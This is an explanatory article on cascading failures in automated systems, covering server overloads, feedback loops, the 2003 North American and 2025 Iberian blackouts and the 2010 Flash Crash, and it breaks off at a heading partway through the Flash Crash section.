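# Sudden cascading failures in automated systems, and what they imply about AI

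## What a cascading failure is

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down and causes other parts to break down, so that the damage far exceeds the first fault. Power grids, stock markets and cloud services (computing that companies rent over the internet) have suffered such failures, some within seconds. All three rely on automation, meaning machines and programs that act without waiting for a person. Automation usually stops small faults from spreading, but in a cascade it passes them from one part of the system to the next.

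*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, gives an example. Two groups of servers, A and B, share the work of answering search requests. A handles 1,000 requests a second. When B fails, its traffic moves to A, which then receives 1,200 requests a second, more than it can handle. A's servers run short of memory and processing time. Some crash and others answer too late to be of use, so the number of requests A answers successfully drops well below 1,000 a second.

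That drop makes this a cascade. If A had turned away the extra 200 requests, one request in six would have failed, in proportion to the loss of B. Instead, A now fails users whom B never served. If there are more groups of servers, the load balancer (the program that distributes requests) sends A's traffic to them and overloads them too. Google estimates that an overload can spread through a whole service in a couple of minutes.

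### The vocabulary

The event that sets off a failure is its trigger. Here the trigger is the failure of B, which explains little by itself. B's failure did so much harm because A had no room for another 200 requests a second, which made no difference while B was running. A defect that goes unnoticed until particular conditions expose it is called a latent fault. The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that every complex system contains a changing mixture of latent faults, each too minor to cause an accident alone. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to see in advance how any one of them might contribute to a disaster. Cook also rejects the idea of a "root cause", since an accident needs several faults at once. Distinguishing the trigger from the latent fault is useful even to an investigator who doesn't go that far and still asks which fault would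 have been easiest to fix.

B's traffic reached A through failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed part to a backup. The switch typically happens "without human intervention or warning", according to the entry *failover* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Failover is a good safety measure as long as the backup has spare capacity. If it has none, the added work overloads the backup and the failure spreads.

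Google defines a cascading failure in terms of positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Its handbook uses retries as an example. Suppose a server can answer 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100. The programs that sent those 100 try again a second later, on top of the usual 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. A second later those 200 are sent again, so the server receives 10,300 and rejects 300. Demand from users has not changed; the extra load consists entirely of retries. If handling them uses up enough memory and processing time, the server crashes and its traffic moves to neighbouring servers.

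A circuit breaker interrupts a loop like this one. The name comes from the household switch that cuts the current before the wiring overheats. In automated systems, it means a rule that automatically halts activity when some quantity crosses a limit. Google recommends one such rule, a "retry budget", which lets a program retry failed requests only, say, 60 times a minute. Some users get an error message, but the retries cannot pile up.

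How far a fault spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes. According to *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook on networks, a cascade dies out, often quickly, if each failure causes on average fewer than one more. If the average is one or more, the cascade continues until every part has failed. When each failure causes k others on average and k is below 1, the expected total number of failures is 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k). Counting the initial fault, that is two failures when k is 0.5, ten when k is 0.9, and a hundred when k is 0.99. A system can therefore get most of the way to the threshold with only a modest increase in failures, then get much worse with a small further rise in k. During a real cascade, k also changes. In the server example, every crash leaves the surviving servers closer to their limits, so k rises as the failure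 spreads.

A system is tightly coupled when its parts affect one another quickly and with little slack, leaving no time to step in. By contrast, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the designers of air traffic control deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into separate sectors and having controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

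A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Google describes an example in which a program with badly chosen memory settings spends too much processor time freeing memory. Its requests slow down, so more of them are in progress at once, and they take up memory that the program had been using to store ready-made answers. With fewer stored answers, it passes more requests to a second program, which runs out of capacity. Engineers who look after only the second program will see a surge in requests and have little reason to suspect the first program's memory settings. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for the disasters he expected from systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling.

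### Three ways in which damage grows

Load can move from failed parts to working ones, as it did from B to A. When a city closes one bridge, drivers jam the next one. *A model for cascading failures in complex networks* gives internet routers and power grids as examples. In its internet example, traffic rerouted around a broken router can overload other routers that lack the capacity for it, and those send it on to still others. The damage stops spreading when the load reaches parts with enough spare capacity to carry it.

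Damage can also grow because automated actors react to each other. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how two sellers' pricing programs, each setting its price from the other's, drove up the price of a book that nobody was buying. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each, and their prices rose again the next day. Eisen worked out the programs' rules from the prices. About once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it did not own the book and would have to buy it from the first to fill an order.

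The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. If the product had been below one, the prices would have fallen instead, and probably nobody would have written about them. Both programs followed their owners' instructions exactly, but nothing checked whether the resulting prices made sense. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed and the first seller's copy went back to $106.23.

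The remaining way is for many copies to share one defect. A flaw in a popular model of phone can leave all its owners without an alarm on the same morning. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many parts fail at once because they share a defect or a supplier. (Some standards prefer "common-cause" and use "common-mode" more narrowly.) The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its definition that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy, or keeping spares, less effective. If two machines each fail on one day in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will be down together on one day in a million. If every failure comes from a shared defect, both will be down on one day in a thousand, so the second machine doesn't improve reliability.

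A common-mode failure is not strictly a cascade. *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, quotes standards that say the individual failures are not consequences of one another, and indeed nothing passes from phone to phone. But a shared defect can start a true cascade if it takes out enough machines at once to overload the rest. A common-mode failure also calls for a different defence. Spare capacity protects against shifting load, but it is useless against a shared defect if the spare machines have it too. More capacity would not have helped in the case of the two booksellers, where a simple price ceiling would have been enough.

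### Why speed matters

The booksellers' programs ran through their loop about once a day, so anyone who looked at the page had hours to step in. Starting from the sensible prices the sellers returned to, the same two rules need about 51 rounds to reach $23.7 million, which takes seven weeks at one round a day. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, give two milliseconds as an example of the shortest time in which stock market information updates. At that speed, the 51 rounds take a tenth of a second.

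People cannot respond usefully to anything within a tenth of a second. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs at least about one second to notice a signal and physically respond. Johnson and colleagues also mention a trading chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds, so it could prepare more than a million trades, one after another, in that second.

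One second is enough only for a reflex, and a person facing an unfamiliar fault has to understand it first. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists the steps in its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Operators must detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. ONR therefore expects a plant's safety systems to manage for about 30 minutes without human action, and to start automatically when a fault develops faster than that. The half hour is a cautious design rule, not a measurement of how slow people are. It comes from power reactors, where diagnosis can be difficult, and ONR lets the operators of simpler facilities argue that it should not apply to them.

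Software companies expect faster responses. Google's *Being On-Call*, another chapter of the handbook, gives five minutes as a typical limit for an engineer to respond to an alert about a time-critical service, and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. An overload can spread through a service in a couple of minutes, so even an engineer who responds within five may arrive after it has finished spreading, and will still need to diagnose it.

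Speed also makes it harder to find out afterwards what happened. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden jumps and drops in the prices of individual stocks between 2006 and 2011, each of more than 0.8 per cent and each over in less than 1.5 seconds. They attributed them to trading programs crowding into the same few strategies at speeds that shut people out. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied a very similar definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. (The rise is less dramatic than it looks, since 444 of the later events hit American Airlines shares on a single day, in the middle of a trading frenzy.)

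Henrichs and colleagues instead think the evidence suggests thin liquidity, which means that there are few standing offers to buy or sell near the current price, so an ordinary order can move the price a long way. Larger price jumps went with smaller trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began. People can cause thin liquidity by cancelling their offers, just as programs can. The three physicists had no access to the full list of standing offers and do not rule out other mechanisms. But their result is a reason not to conclude that machines were reacting to each other just because an event was too fast for people to stop.

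### Two views of AI, and the choice of cases

With AI, these systems include programs that learn their behaviour from data, whereas older automation mostly follows rules that people wrote. The magnifier view is that AI makes known weaknesses worse but adds no new kind of failure, while the new-kind view is that AI can fail in ways that have no precedent in earlier automated systems. Both are compatible with Cook's observation that new technology often creates new ways for rare, large accidents to happen. They differ on whether AI would cause such accidents through familiar mechanisms, such as the three above, or through something else.

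The cases that follow, beginning with the North American blackout of 2003, meet three conditions. Automation caused the failure or spread it, the failure unfolded in seconds to hours, and there is an investigation or a detailed account of it. These conditions select for large failures, because hardly anyone writes a report on a fault that a backup absorbed. Cook thinks that built-in defences stop most faults and that the people running the system stop most of the rest. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a small fault grows, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

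## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in northern Ohio blacked out large parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply within seconds. Official inquiries have reconstructed both events, in places to a fraction of a second.

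A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. Power divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, without anyone directing it along particular lines, and when one line drops out, its share moves to the others at once. Protective relays on each line measure current and voltage. When the readings indicate a short circuit, a relay "trips" the line by opening a switch that takes it out of service, often in less than a tenth of a second. Tripping saves the line from damage but leaves the other lines with more to carry.

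Because equipment sometimes fails, grid operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to make it ready for the next. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid in northern Ohio still met this requirement at 15:05 on the day of the blackout and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, but an hour later it could no longer be saved.

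### Ohio without alarms

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, collected far more measurements than its operators could watch, so they relied on software that raised an alarm when a line failed or a reading crossed a limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggests that the program stalled while processing one alarm, and that new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The system did not warn the operators that the alarm software had failed, so the grid appeared normal to them. Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate readings to neighbouring companies.

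When the server that ran the alarm program failed at 14:41, its work moved automatically to a backup, which made matters worse. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers, and by 15:08 they had restarted the first one. All its programs appeared to be running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still down. At 15:42 an operator finally told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

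The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, might have warned FirstEnergy earlier. Every five minutes its computer model estimated the state of the grid from the latest measurements, and another program used the result to test which lines would overload if something else failed. At about 12:15 the model gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the five-minute schedule to investigate, corrected the error and went to lunch, having forgotten to switch the schedule back on. His colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then the model had another error. A line in southern Ohio had hit a tree and gone out of service at 14:02, and the model still counted it as in service. The engineer working on the problem asked a MISO operator, who also thought the line was in service. They found the mistake only after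 phoning the neighbouring grid operator, and the model was back on its automatic schedule at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three of its main lines in 36 minutes because they touched trees. The Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05:41, carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Hanna–Juniper followed at 15:32:03, at 88 per cent, and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35, at 93 per cent of its emergency rating. A loaded line heats up, expands and sags, and each loss put more load on the remaining lines. But none of the three exceeded its emergency rating, so the Task Force blames the trees, which had grown into space that should have been clear. Star–South Canton had first touched its tree at 14:27. It returned to service automatically, and repeated contacts burned the branches back far enough for the line to keep running for another hour.

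The control room therefore did have some warning, though not from its alarms. American Electric Power, which owned the other end of Star–South Canton, phoned at 14:32 about the first contact and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A tree-trimming crew saw the contact on Hanna–Juniper from nearby but reported the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on that one. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about its jumping voltage, and in the last call, at 15:46, they said, "We ain't going to be here much longer." FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues with each other, and one of them sat across the hall from the rest. They didn't know that the alarms were dead, so they took the lack of alarms as evidence against the callers. If they had known, they could have checked the readings by hand.

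A utility in this position can still cut off some customers on purpose, which engineers call load shedding. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts (MW) around Cleveland and Akron, a little over a fifth of the demand there, would have prevented the loss of the next main line and so the wider blackout, which eventually took out 61,800 MW. The Task Force is not quite consistent about the deadline. In one passage it allows any time before 16:05:57, but in another it warns that 15:46 may already have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding scheme and did not try to shed load by hand.

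### From Sammis–Star to Ontario

After three main lines failed, their power moved to smaller lines, which began to fail at 15:39. One of them, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later the Sammis–Star line tripped, cutting the main path for power from eastern Ohio into the north of the state.

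A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line even though the line had touched nothing. The relay calculated impedance by dividing voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and sharply raises the current, so low impedance normally means a fault. That afternoon the voltage at one end of the line was about 91 per cent of normal, and the current was 20 per cent above the line's rating. The impedance was therefore about a quarter lower than it would be at normal voltage and full rated current (0.91/1.20 ≈ 0.76). This was low enough to trigger the relay's "zone 3" setting, which covers faults well beyond the end of the line in case another relay fails to act. The Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

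In the next five minutes, thirteen more major lines tripped on zone 3 settings, or on others adjusted to work the same way. For most of that time the grid settled after each loss. Then, from 16:10:36, several lines across Michigan tripped within about two seconds and cut Detroit off from the west. The last main line from Cleveland to Pennsylvania tripped just afterwards. Power for Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland now had to go around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York reacted to the surge as they would to a short circuit. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation of its own.

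New York City's utility automatically disconnected more than 40 per cent of its load, but the city still lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation to match its demand after it separated from the rest of the grid. To the south and west, denser networks of high-voltage lines absorbed the power swings. The power was out for four days in some parts of the United States, and estimates of the US cost range from 4 to 10 billion dollars.

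Judging by the Dale–West Canton line, the Task Force thought that without the zone 3 trips, many overloaded lines might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, and the grid would probably have stayed stable between failures. That could have given operators 15 minutes to an hour to recognise the problem and shed load. The Task Force concluded that the relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it, and called them a "common mode of failure". Each relay applied its rule correctly to its own line, but none of the rules took account of the other relays' actions.

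### The arithmetic of shifted load

The blackout of 9 November 1965 began when a single backup relay opened one of five lines carrying power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The other four tripped one after another within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting power swings blacked out much of the north-east.

Suppose ten identical lines, each with a capacity of 100, share a load of 800. Each carries 80. If one fails, the other nine carry 88.9 each. If two fail, the other eight carry exactly 100 each, and the system just holds. If three fail, the other seven would have to carry 114 each, so they all fail. Now raise the load to 950, so that each line carries 95. If one line fails, the other nine would have to carry 105.6 each, so they all fail.

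If n lines of capacity C share a load L equally, they can survive the loss of m lines as long as L/(n − m) is no more than C, so m can be at most n − L/C. For ten lines of capacity 100, that limit is 2 at a load of 800 and 0.5 at a load of 950, which in practice means none. A rise in load of less than a fifth has left the system unable to survive the loss of even one line. Checking each line by itself would not reveal this, because every line is still within its limit. Operators therefore have to test what would happen if another line failed, which MISO's staff could not do for most of that afternoon.

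The same arithmetic explains load shedding. After three losses at a load of 800, cutting 100 leaves 700 for seven lines, and the system survives with seven-eighths of its customers still supplied. After a fourth loss, the cut has to be 200. Delay also increased the necessary cut in Ohio. The Task Force's simulations suggest that cutting between 500 and 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, but that a cut of 1,500 MW was needed once Star–South Canton and the smaller lines had failed.

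Real lines do not share load equally. When Harding–Chamberlin tripped, Hanna–Juniper took most of its load, and when Hanna–Juniper tripped, the estimated load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating. A line can also fail well below its rating. Harding–Chamberlin failed at 44 per cent because of an overgrown tree beneath it, a latent fault that had lowered the line's capacity without changing any figure in the control room.

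### How large blackouts get

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman proposed a more abstract model in 2004, in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*. A branching process leaves out the layout of the lines and uses only k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The expected total from one initial failure, including that failure, is 1/(1 − k), as before, or 20 when k = 0.95.

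The load on the grid determines k. If 100 lines have spare capacity spread evenly between 0 and 50 units, and each failure adds 0.4 units to every other line, then each failure pushes 0.4/50 of the lines, or 0.8 lines on average, over their limits. So k is 0.8, and a cascade involves five failures on average. If demand grows until the spare capacity is spread between 0 and 25 units, k doubles to 1.6 and a single failure can spread through the entire grid.

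Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure causes varies randomly around k, following a Poisson distribution, then at k = 0.95 about 39 per cent of initial failures cause no others. A few cascades run into the hundreds of failures, which raises the average to 20 and the standard deviation to 87. At k = 0.5 the standard deviation is only 2. A grid close to the threshold can therefore go for years with mostly harmless faults, and its operators would learn little about k from them.

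At k = 1, the chance that a cascade reaches at least n failures is roughly 0.8/√n, or 8 per cent for a hundred failures and 0.8 per cent for ten thousand. This is a power law, meaning that a tenfold increase in size always divides the probability by the same factor. Power laws have heavy tails, so very large events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes what happens on either side of the threshold. When k is below 1, the power law holds up to a certain size, beyond which the probability falls steeply. When k is above 1, many cascades die out early and the others bring down most of the system.

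The sizes of real blackouts have a heavy-tailed distribution. Carreras and his colleagues analysed North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that frequency fell with size roughly as a power law. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) puts the exponent for energy not supplied between 1.3 and 2.0 in those data, 1.6 in New Zealand and 1.8 in China. The exponent for a branching process at k = 1 is 1.5. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar also found strong support for a power law in North American records from 1984 to 2006, and no sign that large blackouts had become less frequent.

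A rough match between the model's exponent and those in the records is weak evidence that grids operate close to k = 1, because the model counts failed parts, whereas the records measure lost energy, lost power or customers cut off. Some researchers believe that grids drift towards k = 1 by themselves, because utilities let growing demand use up their spare capacity until a large blackout makes them invest. The Task Force observed that North American utilities had added hardly any major lines in 10 to 15 years, which fits the first half of that explanation. But *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* cautions that nobody has explained how the process works.

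A rival explanation is that blackout sizes may have a heavy tail mainly because city sizes do. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) compared the number of customers affected in US blackouts between 2002 and 2018 with the sizes of US cities. Both follow power laws, with exponents of 1.31 ± 0.08 for the blackouts and 1.37 ± 0.06 for the cities.

In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law described only 15 per cent of events when measured by energy not supplied, under 10 per cent by power lost and 17 per cent by restoration time. The smallest of these groups contains 57 events, which is few for fitting a curve. The curve must also have an upper limit, because no blackout can be larger than the grid.

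How often large blackouts occur matters for deciding which blackouts are worth preventing. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that in North America a blackout at least ten times as large was about a tenth as likely, and concluded that large blackouts carry much more of the total risk than small ones. The numbers don't quite support this, because if blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as frequent and cost ten times as much, each tenfold range of sizes contributes the same amount to the expected cost. Large blackouts contribute more only if cost rises faster than size, which may well be true of outages that last for days but needs separate evidence. Even an equal share is far more than large blackouts would contribute if blackout sizes followed a bell curve.

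### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years began with too much voltage. Forty-nine experts from grid operators and regulators investigated it, and they call it the first blackout of its kind. Their findings appear in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

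Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it. A long high-voltage line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of power and supplies it when it carries very little, so voltage tends to be high on a lightly loaded grid. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power stations absorb more.

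Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Later, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure and damped these oscillations, but this left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The voltage had at times been too low during the oscillations, so the operators had disconnected shunt reactors, and they did not reconnect all of them afterwards.

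By 12:32 the grid seemed calm. Over the next minute, according to Power Magazine, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units when it produces 100 will absorb only 12 when it produces 60, even if the grid needs it to absorb more. Smaller wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected, removing another 208 MW. Some rooftop solar panels also switched off because of the high voltage, so the houses they supplied drew more power from the grid. All of this pushed the voltage higher.

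Most of the times below come from ENTSO-E's panel. The last is from a presentation by EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the electricity industry.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
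| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France goes |

The trips with listed figures total 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of the load that Spain was about to lose. They did so much damage because of positive feedback. High voltage made generators disconnect. Each had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect. The Spanish government's inquiry also found a chain reaction, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain*. With so much generation gone, the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second, fell to 48.

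Automatic load shedding started in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. The rules for classifying grid incidents were not designed for such a fast failure either. According to part of the panel's report, reprinted by a Spanish legal blog in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its reference value for 16 seconds. The rules count this as a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

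Some of the generators probably disconnected too early. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage while the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid on its other side stood at 417.9 kV. That was within Spain's limit of 435 kV, so the excess voltage must have been on the generators' side. The panel found that some local networks linking generators to the grid controlled voltage in ways that did not suit the wider system, and that many protection settings departed from the requirements or from what the system needed. Spain's limit, which is higher than Portugal's 420 kV, added to the danger by leaving little room between voltages that operators regarded as normal and those at which equipment disconnects.

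Portugal needed 12 hours to restore its supply and Spain needed 16, according to the trade site Digital Substation. To restart a dead grid, operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, restore power to small areas around them, and then connect those areas. The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, has since warned that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

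### The dispute over responsibility

ENTSO-E's panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. Every party can find something in its list of causes to use against the others. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, switched its shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 it had about 58 per cent of their capacity connected and no time to connect the rest. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty. Wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage at all.

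The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association, Marina Serrano, says that the company ran the grid that day with less synchronous generation than on any other day of the year. (Synchronous generators are the heavy rotating machines in nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants, which can help steady the voltage.) She also accuses it of failing to fix a weakness in voltage control that had already set off repeated alerts. Her complaint and the panel's finding about the power stations can both be correct. The sequence of events is largely settled, but the parties still dispute whose duty it was to keep a safe margin.

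The CNMC has opened about 50 cases and, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), expects to close them in March 2027, finishing with Red Eléctrica's. The first fines it proposed, in early December 2026, were for minor infringements and capped at 600,000 euros. Only three cases are in the "very serious" category, and El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) names Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, among the firms concerned. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that the oil company Repsol is already suing Spanish power companies for 120 million euros.

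Public debate has mostly been about renewable energy. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). This slightly oversimplifies the matter, since his own panel lists the wind and solar plants' fixed power factor among the causes, but the fault lay in how these plants operated. The panel recommends changing the control mode and voltage response of generators, and considers its remedies already technically feasible.

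### Time to act

FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the loss of their first main line and the loss of Sammis–Star, and with working alarms they could have used that time to respond. In Spain, the grid separated from France 24 seconds after the trip at Granada and only five seconds after the trips in Badajoz at 12:33:16. Even a perfect alarm at that point would have left an operator time to read it but not to act.

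The Spanish operators had their chance to act earlier, during the two hours when they were watching the unsteady voltage. Each step they took made sense at the time. Damping the oscillations removed a real danger, and disconnecting the reactors corrected a voltage that was too low. Together, these steps left the grid nearer to a limit that it had not been close to before, which is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity. From 16:10:36, events in Ohio moved as fast as they did in Spain, leaving operators no time to act, and the Task Force could find no way that any one region might have protected itself.

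The remedies differ even more than the timing. In Ohio the lines were carrying too much power, and cutting off some customers early enough would have kept it on for the rest. More spare line capacity would not have helped in Spain, where many lines were carrying too little. The ten-line arithmetic fits Ohio but suggests the wrong remedy for Spain. The branching model fits both because k is a count of further failures, however one leads to another. For the same reason, engineers cannot use the model to decide what to do about the failures.

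Automatic devices can spread a cascade or slow it, depending on how they affect the equipment around them. When a relay trips an overloaded line, the lines around it have to carry more, and the relays in Ohio acted too fast. A reactor that connects itself as the voltage rises makes it less likely that the next generator will disconnect, but in Spain someone had to switch the reactors. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Ohio that automatic devices should be slower, or from Spain that there should be more of them.

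## The stock market Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and regained most of the loss over the next 15 minutes. No news explains either move. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes.

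The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their staff released the final findings that September. Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash.

### Standing offers and fast traders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell at once has to accept the highest price any buyer is offering. When a large seller has used up all the offers at that price, the next sale takes place at a lower one. If buyers are offering to take 500 contracts at each price step, an order to sell 2,000 uses up four steps. If they are offering to take only 50, the same order uses up forty. Liquidity is much lower in the second case,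 and it can disappear quickly because traders can cancel their offers at any moment.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and one contract was then worth about $55,000. SPY, a fund traded on the stock market, follows the same index. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY. These trades keep the two prices close together, but they also spread a fall in one market to the other.

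High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they seldom hold large positions for long. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May 2010. Of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, the researchers classed only 16 as high-frequency traders, but these made up 34 per cent of the trading volume on the three days before the crash.

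### From 14:32 to 14:45

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the market was already under stress because of the European debt crisis. At 14:32 New York time, the fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

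High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought much of what the program sold at first. The arbitrageurs then sold SPY or individual shares, which moved the selling pressure into the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell too. From 14:41 to 14:44 the E-mini fell by 3 per cent. By the regulators' count, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts between 14:45:13 and 14:45:27, many with one another, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about the same time.

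Other buyers were leaving, and by 14:45:28 the standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Waddell & Reed's program had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute on average, so it could have used up all of these offers in 24 seconds. Buyers can refuse to trade, unlike the overloaded power lines in Ohio, which had to carry the load from lines that had failed. Each buyer who withdraws leaves fewer offers to absorb the next sale, so the price falls further and the remaining buyers have more reason to withdraw.

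At 14:45:28 a circuit breaker at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It activates when the waiting orders would push the price more than six index points, or about half a per cent, in one rush. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but many programs can place new orders in that time. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. When trading resumed at 14:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

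Some of the worst prices for individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many investors had left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price, and these now added to the selling. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was a sensible precaution for one firm, but so many firms stopped at once that almost nobody was left to buy. Some shares sold at "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as one cent, which dealers posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Between 14:40 and 15:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 14:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

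### How the selling sped up

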